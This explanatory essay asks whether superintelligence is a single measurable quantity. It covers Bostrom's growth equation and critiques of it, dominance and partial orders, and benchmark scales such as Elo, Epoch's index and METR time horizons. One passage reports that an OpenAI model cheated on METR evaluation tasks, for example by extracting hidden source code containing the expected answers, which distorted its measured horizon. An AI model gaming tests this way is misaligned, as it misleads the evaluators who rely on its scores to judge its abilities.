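# Whether superintelligence is a measurable quantity that can be maximised, and whether its dimensions trade off

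## What does it mean to treat superintelligence as a quantity?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of any human. It is central to arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), and people who make those arguments often describe it as the upper part of a scale that machines climb from the level of animals to that of humans and beyond. Critics reply that there is no such scale because intelligence is a bundle of abilities, so "how much intelligence does this machine have?" is a badly formed question.

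In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...".

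Both definitions compare a machine with people activity by activity, and neither contains a number. In another passage, which organism.earth transcribes, Good judged machines to be faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but behind them in imagination. Someone could accept either definition and still deny that intelligence has a unit or a scale.

### The variable in the growth equation

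The quantity enters with the story of growth. Bostrom describes a system that starts below the human baseline, draws level with it, later matches the combined intellect of humanity and finally goes far past that. He also writes an equation for the climb:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort applied to improving it (Bostrom's "optimization power"), and R is the difficulty of improving it further (his "recalcitrance"). Once the system does most of the work on itself, O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, I grows exponentially. If O rises more than proportionally with I, I can reach infinity in a finite time, as it does after 18 months in one of Bostrom's illustrations.

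Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to this step. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of the book, he criticised Bostrom for assuming that intelligence is a potentially infinite quantity with a single well-defined value. Davis anticipated the reply that this was only a simplification, but he thought Bostrom's case for expecting a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence was much weaker without it.

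Davis granted that some related properties, such as processing speed, brain size and memory, really are quantities. But nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across species, because there is no useful measure of animal intelligence to compare them with, and they seem to have little to do with differences in intelligence between people. He added that extra speed only saves time, since a machine that runs ten times slower than another can do everything the faster one does if its users will wait ten times as long.

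Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, observes that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a man. Davis accepted this observation but rejected the inference that AI developers will therefore cross the smaller gap sooner. Researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking that all people share. Even a perfectly good scale of intelligence would not solve this problem, because the distance between two points on a scale does not measure how hard it is to get from one to the other.

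In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes. MIRI is right about the wording. Bostrom says that his equations are illustrative, and that the trajectory with the infinite value would break down as the system neared the physical limits of information processing. He calls the one-dimensional picture inessential and suggests representing a mind's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space. He even ridicules the idea of a single score. He writes that if a future AI were shown to have an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might be little more than a collection of special-purpose programs for IQ questions.

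That settles what Bostrom asserts, but it does not answer Davis's complaint about what the fast climb depends on. MIRI addresses this with a separate argument. It cites a version of the explosion argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that uses programming ability in place of intelligence. It then lists the questions that decide the matter, including whether the ability that drives self-improvement will keep accelerating or repeatedly stall, and whether its gains will spread to the abilities people worry about, such as strategy and hacking, or leave those far behind. On MIRI's reading, Bostrom can expect a fast or moderate explosion without any single variable I. He then needs the additional premise that gains in one ability carry over to others, which a one-dimensional model already includes.

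Tracing the word "intelligence" through Bostrom's book reveals the same missing premise. On page 22 it covers performance in nearly everything humans do with their minds. Around pages 70 to 76 it is a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness. By page 107 it means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The case for self-improvement starts from the page 22 sense (building AI is something humans do with their minds, so a superintelligence will be better at it) and then calculates with the measurable amount. But a system can get better at building AI without increasing any general quantity; it may have to improve dozens of separate skills, each in its own way. Bostrom's later claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal is easiest to defend if intelligence means skill at planning, and harder to defend for a mind that also matches humans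 at moral reflection. Each time an argument changes the sense of its main term, it needs a premise connecting the two senses. Such premises may be defensible here, but they still have to be supplied.

MIRI's answer to Davis is stronger on speed. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and roughly 2,700 years in a day. "Saving time" on that scale would be a major practical advantage, whether or not it counts as intelligence in some deeper sense, although MIRI concedes that experiments and construction can hold a fast thinker back.

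MIRI also defends talking loosely about quantities. It imagines a Sumerian merchant, shortly after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" grow at an accelerating rate. That level is not a precise magnitude, and historians would now distinguish several explosions of knowledge, but the merchant would still have foreseen something true. This is a fair defence of rough concepts, but the merchant would have been right only about the direction of the change. He could not have said how fast it would come, and Davis's dispute was about speed.

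Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would kill humanity, concede that intelligence has more than one dimension. On the book's website, they answer no to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* (a scalar is a quantity that a single number captures), and they cite Davis as an example of the critique. They allow that more computing hardware may not always yield smarter machines and that greater intelligence may not always yield greater power. But they say that animal intelligence is not a scalar either, and humans still outclass chimpanzees by a wide and obvious margin. They argue that a comparable gap could open between machines and humans. The chimpanzee example shows that one species can be far behind another even though intelligence has many dimensions, but other evidence is needed to judge whether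 machines will open such a gap.

### Ranking every mind on one line

A second group of critics focuses less on growth than on whether intelligent agents can be ranked. In the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents form a total order, meaning that for any two agents, either one ranks above the other or they rank equally. He added that neither man discusses intelligence at any length. Müller's shorter handbook chapter, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), uses "well-ordered" instead. In mathematics, that is a stronger condition, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require, under which every group of agents must also have a lowest member. The 2026 revision of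 the encyclopedia entry omits the remark from its section on superintelligence.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, goes further. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He rejects the common picture of intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels, or as a ladder with a rung for each species, because nobody can put a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale in the right order. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but has other abilities that are weak by human standards. Kelly would replace the ladder with a space of possible minds, each with its own mixture of abilities. He expects future machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that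 "no one entity will do all we do better".

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To score a system on that ability, someone would have to list the types of task, give each a weight, rate the system on every one and combine the ratings. They argue that one way of doing this might give a score of 3.56, but there will always be an equally plausible way that gives a very different score.

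They also doubt the usual landmark on the scale, "human level". It shifts because people stop counting an achievement as a mark of intelligence once machines manage it, as happened with chess. It also favours what humans happen to do well. Humans acquire language easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and a standard set by other creatures would require different abilities. They think IQ tests do not help, because language models already score above the human average on some of them, and those scores do not show that the models have a human range of abilities. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with errors that few people would make.

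The argument about weights is persuasive where systems have mixed strengths. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also rely on a condition they state only in passing: a single score loses a great deal of information *to the extent that* different abilities are weakly correlated. If systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at most others, a rough ranking loses much less. Whether that is true of AI systems is an empirical question, which the argument about weights cannot settle.

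### Four claims that the dispute runs together

The discussion so far involves at least four claims: that intelligence is measurable, that a single ranking covers all minds, that intelligence can rise without limit, and that its components do not trade off. Two abilities trade off if raising one lowers the other while resources stay fixed.

These four claims about intelligence are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others. The speed of a car, for example, can be measured and used to rank all cars. But speed has a limit, since nothing can travel faster than light, and it involves a trade-off, since gearing a car with a given engine for a higher top speed reduces its pulling power. Davis disputes that intelligence can be measured and that it has no limit. Müller, Chilson and Schwitzgebel comment on the ranking. Kelly rejects all four claims, and he expects trade-offs because of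 an engineering maxim that no design can be the best at everything.

There are also different grades of measurement. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one length is twice another.

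Writers on superintelligence make claims that need three different kinds of scale. "More intelligent than any human" needs only an order. Comparing the gap between Einstein and the village idiot with the gap between man and mouse needs equal steps. Growth in proportion to current intelligence also needs a true zero. Suppose a system's intelligence doubles every year, going 1, 2, 4, 8. If each value is replaced with its logarithm to base 2, the series becomes 0, 1, 2, 3. Both series put the system's successive versions in the same order, but the first grows exponentially and the second linearly. If the scale captures only order, there is no fact about which curve is correct. A linear ordering on the vertical axis is necessary for intelligence to grow exponentially, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, but it is not sufficient.

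### Comparison without a single scale

Kelly's inference that "smarter than humans" is meaningless if intelligence has many dimensions fails for a different reason, which Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten keeps an open mind about whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but says it is incorrect that "smarter than humans" would then mean nothing. His example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, among other skills. Every major league center fielder is still vastly better at the position than Felten, because each of them beats him by far at every component.

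This relation is called dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything under consideration and better at something. An example with two abilities shows how far dominance can rank systems. Suppose four systems have these scores in mathematics and negotiation, and two judges add up the scores, one weighting both abilities equally and the other counting mathematics ten times as heavily.

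| System | Mathematics | Negotiation | Total at 1:1 | Total at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 18 | 99 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 14 | 104 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 66 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 22 | 121 |

A and B change places as the weights change. With equal weights A leads by 18 to 14, at 5:1 they tie at 54, and at 10:1 B leads by 104 to 99. The judges can't tell from the scores which weights are right, so whether "A is more intelligent than B" is true depends as much on the choice of weights as on A and B. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the same situation with Model X and Model Y.

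A, however, beats C under any positive weights, because it leads by three points in each column. D beats all the others in the same way. In general, the difference between two weighted totals is the sum of the differences on each ability, each multiplied by its weight. If none of those differences is negative and at least one is positive, the sum is positive for any positive weights. If the other system leads on any ability, a judge can reverse the result by giving that ability enough weight. Judges who use positive weights therefore all agree on which system is better exactly when one dominates the other.

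Dominance also stays the same under a change of scale, while a ranking by weighted totals can change. Suppose mathematicians decide that the step from 9 to 10 was much bigger than it looked, and relabel the scores so that B's 10 becomes 20 and D's 11 becomes 21. The systems' skills and their order in mathematics are unchanged, but with equal weights B now leads A by 24 to 18. A still dominates C, and D still dominates everyone, because dominance depends only on the order within each ability and so requires only an ordinal scale for each.

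A ranking of this sort, which settles some pairs and leaves others open, is a partial order. Kelly treats the lack of a total order as the lack of any order. In the example, five of the six pairs have the same winner under equal weights and at 10:1, and four (A over C, and D over A, B and C) have the same winner under any positive weights. The winners of the other two pairs, A against B and B against C, depend on the judge's weights.

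The best options in a partial order form what economists and engineers call the Pareto frontier, the set of options on which no ability can improve without a loss in another. If A, B and C are the only systems anyone can build, the frontier consists of A and B, and a builder who wants B's mathematics must accept its poor negotiation. Once someone builds D, the frontier is D alone. Having to choose between strengths at one moment therefore doesn't prove that the choice is permanent. The example doesn't show whether a system like D can be built with the resources at hand.

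A reader pointed out a weakness in Felten's baseball example in a comment on his post. Everyone knows the components of playing center field, and scouts can measure them, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. The length of the list matters a great deal because strict dominance, where one system beats another at everything, is rare over a very long list unless abilities rise and fall together. For example, no human dominates a squirrel if the list includes finding acorns. If two systems are equally strong overall and their abilities vary independently, the chance that one dominates the other is one half for two abilities and 1 in 512 for ten.

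Strict dominance is also more than a decisive advantage requires, as the human position among animals shows. Squirrels have a better memory for acorns than people do, but this has not helped them in any contest with people. Good's definition requires dominance over people in all intellectual activities. Bostrom's is slightly weaker and allows such exceptions, because it requires superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest". Someone still has to decide which domains are of interest and how many exceptions "virtually" permits. That is a mild judgement about weights, since it gives a few abilities a weight near zero and leaves the other weights open. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make a robust comparison when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

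Chilson and Schwitzgebel's forecast that machines will keep some subhuman abilities is therefore separate from their argument about weights, as is Kelly's forecast that no one entity will outdo people at everything. Both are predictions that no D will arrive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel base theirs on the differences between AI and the human brain, which are a good reason to expect an unfamiliar profile of scores but a weaker reason to expect some of those scores to stay below human ones. Felten predicts from the same mixed profile that machines will overtake people gradually, one dimension at a time, with no single date on which they become smarter.

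Dominance gives the direction of a difference but not its size. Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" both require a large difference, but D's two-point lead over A in each column may be trivial or enormous, depending on what a point stands for. For AI systems, the points usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare them. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent on a benchmark need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 80 to 90.

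## Can tests show how much more capable one AI system is than another?

Claims about the size and speed of AI progress are still common. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting twice as good roughly every seven months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 18 months before that. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

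Saying that one AI system is "twice as good" as another, or that capability is "growing exponentially", needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero. An interval scale is enough for saying that capability is improving "twice as fast", or that progress is speeding up or slowing down, because these claims only require comparing one gain with another.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI provides either kind of scale for ability. He separates two steps in interpreting a test, from the result to whatever the test measures, and from there to the ability people care about. Loose connections at both steps are enough to rank ability, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But it doesn't follow that the first person is 50 per cent better, because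 a claim about how much better someone is needs both connections to be almost exact.

Test scores are occasionally proportional to the ability being tested. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, since the race measures almost exactly what people mean by "fast". Football is more typical. A coach can time a player's sprint to a hundredth of a second, but a player who runs 10 per cent faster is not 10 per cent better at football.

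### Percentage points

Suppose a company releases four models, one a year, and they score 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent on the same benchmark. These scores form a ratio scale for the number of correct answers. Treating them as a scale of ability requires assuming that each extra correct answer represents the same amount of ability. On that assumption, progress is slowing, because the yearly gains are 23, 23 and 15 percentage points.

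The assumption is weak at the ends of the scale. A model that scores zero may have some ability that the questions were too hard to detect, and one that scores 100 may have room to improve that the questions were too easy to reveal. Gains in score must shrink near the ceiling, however much the models improve. Lewis points out that the assumption is no stronger in the middle of the scale. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99 per cent of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a per cent, but a system that made scientific breakthroughs in 1 per cent of its attempts would already be transformative.

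Whether AI agents have improved more on shorter or longer tasks can depend on how improvement is measured, as OpenAI's figures on its own research work show. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the agents' success rates without human help. Between March and October 2026, these rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents improved slightly more on the shorter tasks in percentage points (23 against 22), but more on the longer ones by the ratio of new to old success rates (2.7 against 2). Their failure rate fell more on the shorter tasks, by 30 per cent against 25.

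### Odds of winning

Chess has a more principled scale. Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game, with a draw counting as half a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64 per cent, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, and each further 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Equal differences in rating therefore mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400.

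The Bradley–Terry model, from which Elo derives, has a true zero. It gives each player a strength S and sets the odds of A beating B at S_A divided by S_B. A player with a strength of zero always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, multiplied by a constant. Both scales assume that one number per player is enough to predict every pairing. This assumption fails in games with a rock-paper-scissors pattern, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

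The method also works for a benchmark, if each question counts as a game that the model wins by answering correctly. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1, and one that scores 73 per cent has odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7. The four models from the example then look like this:

| Model | Score | Gain in percentage points | Odds of a correct answer | Natural logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
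| First | 27% | – | 0.37 | −1 |
| Second | 50% | 23 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Third | 73% | 23 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Fourth | 88% | 15 | 7.3 | 2 |

Progress slows when measured in percentage points, but it is exponential when measured in odds, since each model has about 2.7 times the odds of the one before. On a scale of the logarithm of the odds, which Elo uses, progress is a steady one unit a year. All three descriptions come from the same answers, and we cannot tell from those answers which one describes the growth of ability.

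Odds of winning are the natural measure of skill in games because being good at a game is very nearly the same as winning it, though Lewis sees a difference even there. The best chess engines would never lose to a human, so their odds of winning are effectively infinite, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win mainly because a player at that level loses only by making a clear mistake, and they don't make any.

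Odds also depend on how small a difference a contest can detect. Lewis imagines two workers, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10 per cent more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will choose Alice nearly every time, while one who notices only differences of 50 per cent or more will choose Bob almost as often as Alice. Alice's odds are far higher with the first employer, although the gap in productivity is the same. Likewise, if one model beats another 99.9 per cent of the time in programming contests, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but it is not necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

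### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near 100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, a technique for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions jointly from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the test-takers, and each benchmark plays the part of a question. The formula is:

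score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as capability passes its difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, models with capabilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 should score 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent. By this method, the four models in the example are therefore equally spaced in capability.

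Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α, which nobody observes directly, by having a computer search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale, because the scores of other models tested on both benchmarks show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty.

The search does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Halving them all and doubling every slope also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit by convention, giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at about 2.65. For the public index (ECI), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point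 is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, ratios between ECI scores have no meaning.

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this equality comes from σ, the link function. The logistic curve makes the step from 27 to 50 per cent as large as the step from 73 to 88. Another curve would space the models differently. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends, and that the two versions fitted the data almost equally well, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores. On the straight line, the gains in the four-model example slow down again.

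Some of the freedom would remain even if everyone agreed on the logistic curve. Define S as e^C and H as e^D. The formula then becomes:

score(m, b) = S^α / (S^α + H^α)

With a slope of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry rule for a game between a model of strength S and a benchmark of strength H. It predicts the same score as the original formula for every model on every benchmark, so no amount of data could show that C is a better scale than S. But when C rises linearly, S grows exponentially. A different relabelling could make the curve reach infinity on a chosen date.

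Lewis concedes that the choice of curve mostly affects fine detail, such as the gaps between neighbouring models. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a graph of one looks much like a graph of the other. He worries more about the assumption that the *same* curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. If models began to improve more slowly while new benchmarks separated them more finely, scores might keep climbing as quickly as before. The method can distinguish the slowdown from the change in benchmarks only if the curve has the same shape on every benchmark. Without that assumption, statisticians can recover only the order of the models, using something close to a method called Mokken scaling.

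This matters for Epoch AI's well-known finding that three of four measures show AI progress speeding up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Lewis observes that the speed-up in 2024 coincided with a surge in new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and he calculates that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Developers may have started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, which would weight the scale towards what the new models do best. He rightly calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the new benchmarks might be better at telling models apart, in which case the method has allowed for this and the acceleration is real.

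The estimate for Anthropic has the same uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's near-doubling refers to progress on the ECI. The figure is a ratio of two slopes, one for each period, and the slopes have meaning beyond the index only if an ECI point represents the same amount of ability in both periods.

### Hours of human work

METR's own measure has a unit that needs no statistics to explain. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI model then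 attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

This is the ECI formula with two changes. METR measures the difficulty of each task by timing people, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' scores. And METR reports h itself, in minutes or hours, while the quantity that corresponds to C is the logarithm of h. The second change is enough to turn a straight line into an exponential curve. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict time horizons fairly well from their index with this conversion:

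time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4's estimated score is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which translate to time horizons of just under four minutes and about three hours. The 1.05-unit difference in score therefore corresponds to an almost 50-fold difference in time horizon.

Minutes have a true zero, so "twice the time horizon" is meaningful. "Twice as capable" follows only if a task that takes people twice as long requires twice the ability, and Lewis doubts that it does. He could recall a multiplication table much faster than a child could work it out, and he would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly. People don't conclude that the student has thousands of times his mathematical ability. Research on test-takers suggests that completion time rises exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty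 and a person's ability. If so, a steady rise in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon because of how people slow down on hard tasks.

Lewis allows that the reverse could be true. Time may be the right measure of ability, and human intuition may compress it, as the ear compresses loudness. But he gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, as 719. If ability is proportional to minutes, the awkward consequence is that this 426-minute increase was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same happens in any series that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

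The number of minutes is itself hard to estimate for strong models. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) says the suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It estimates that 80 per cent of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Opus 4.6 succeeded at some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of the limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

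METR also found that a model could get a lower rating for being more reliable on short tasks. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had failed a few very easy tasks. To fit those failures, the curve had to slope gently, which kept it above 50 per cent for longer. Without them, it could drop steeply and cross 50 per cent sooner.

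GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, raised a further difficulty. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
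| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and it regards any result above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. It still concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its best rivals.

Longer tasks can fix some of this. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Adding longer tasks extends the range that tests can measure, but it doesn't show whether equal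 multiples of human time are equal gains in ability. Testers also have to time new people on the added tasks, and if those people are more or less skilled than the earlier ones, the new times won't be comparable with the old ones.

### What survives a change of scale

All four measures can still support claims about order. Any relabelling of the values that preserves their order will leave the fourth model in the example ahead of the third. It will also leave the gap between the first and fourth models larger than the gap between the second and third, because the larger gap contains the smaller. But order alone doesn't show whether the step from the first model to the second was bigger than the step from the third to the fourth. People can sometimes compare separate gaps by judgement, but only when the gaps differ greatly in size. Lewis does this when he says that the United States and North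 Korea are further apart in democracy than Iceland and the United States.

Some claims about the speed of progress require only a ranking of systems. If one company takes two years to get from the level of GPT-4 to that of GPT-5 and another takes one year, the second was faster on every scale, because both moved between the same two levels. Comparing one company's progress in two successive periods is harder, since each period spans a different range of capability. Even then, a *sudden* change of pace can be identified fairly reliably. Smoothly stretching or squeezing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Lewis's argument is therefore weaker against claims of abrupt acceleration than against comparisons between distant years. His worry about 2024 still applies, because switching to a new kind of test can change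 the scale abruptly and create a break of its own.

Epoch's index predicts test results well, which is evidence that models have a rough common order. Ho and colleagues' formula uses only a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty and slope, yet it explains on average 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, against a median of 62 per cent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. An arbitrary number would not do this, so the index captures something that many tests share, although Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities. But S gives exactly the same predictions as C, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer one spacing to another.

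Time horizons have a different advantage, which is that they are measured in hours of skilled work, a unit employers understand. How much an hour represents depends on who does the work. METR says that the people it times resemble new hires, who don't know the project, and Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than these outsiders on tasks taken from METR's code. Timing faster people would shorten every horizon by a similar factor, so the number of hours would change a great deal but the doubling time would barely change. The choice of success rate also affects the hours much more than the growth rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50 per cent is a low bar, and at 80 per cent the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 12 hours to a little over one. However, METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow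 at very similar rates.

The kind of work matters more. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, which is not true of most jobs. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In OpenAI's own research, where the work is messier, agents finished only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, just before reports of week-long horizons on METR's suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A week-long horizon therefore applies to well-specified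 technical tasks and cannot be used as a measure of general ability.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure for many purposes. METR has tried one such measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which spending on an AI system and spending on human labour buy the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports values between $0 and $3,300 for six models on the task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Dollars have equal steps and a true zero, and we can make claims about cost without a theory of what ability is, but for that reason such claims don't measure ability. What a model earns or saves also depends on prices, products and its users' habits.

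Temperature was once in a similar position. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so equal steps on a mercury thermometer are not quite equal on an alcohol one. Scientists had to refine theory and instruments together for a long time before they had a scale that did not depend on the liquid. Lewis hopes that the study of AI might go the same way, but he sees two obstacles. First, the differences between thermometers were small, whereas growth can be linear on one AI measure and exponential on another. Second, early physicists could check their instruments against the freezing and boiling of water, while AI researchers have few fixed points outside the tests themselves.

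## Can a single definition rank every possible machine?

Benchmarks cover only the tasks that their makers chose. The alternative is to start with a definition of intelligence that covers every task a machine could face, and derive a score from it. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions that come closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter, who both now work at Google DeepMind, also co-authored *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which again places AI systems on a single scale, a "continuum of machine intelligence" that runs past the human level to a theoretical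 endpoint.

Legg and Hutter's equation gives each agent a number that doesn't depend on which other agents exist. They did not want a machine version of IQ, which scores people relative to one another, because the population of machines keeps changing and some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

### How universal intelligence works

In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, a number measuring how well it is doing, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment is whatever produces the observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observations and the winnings are the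 reward. With fair coins the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, but an intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased would switch. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test can be described this way.

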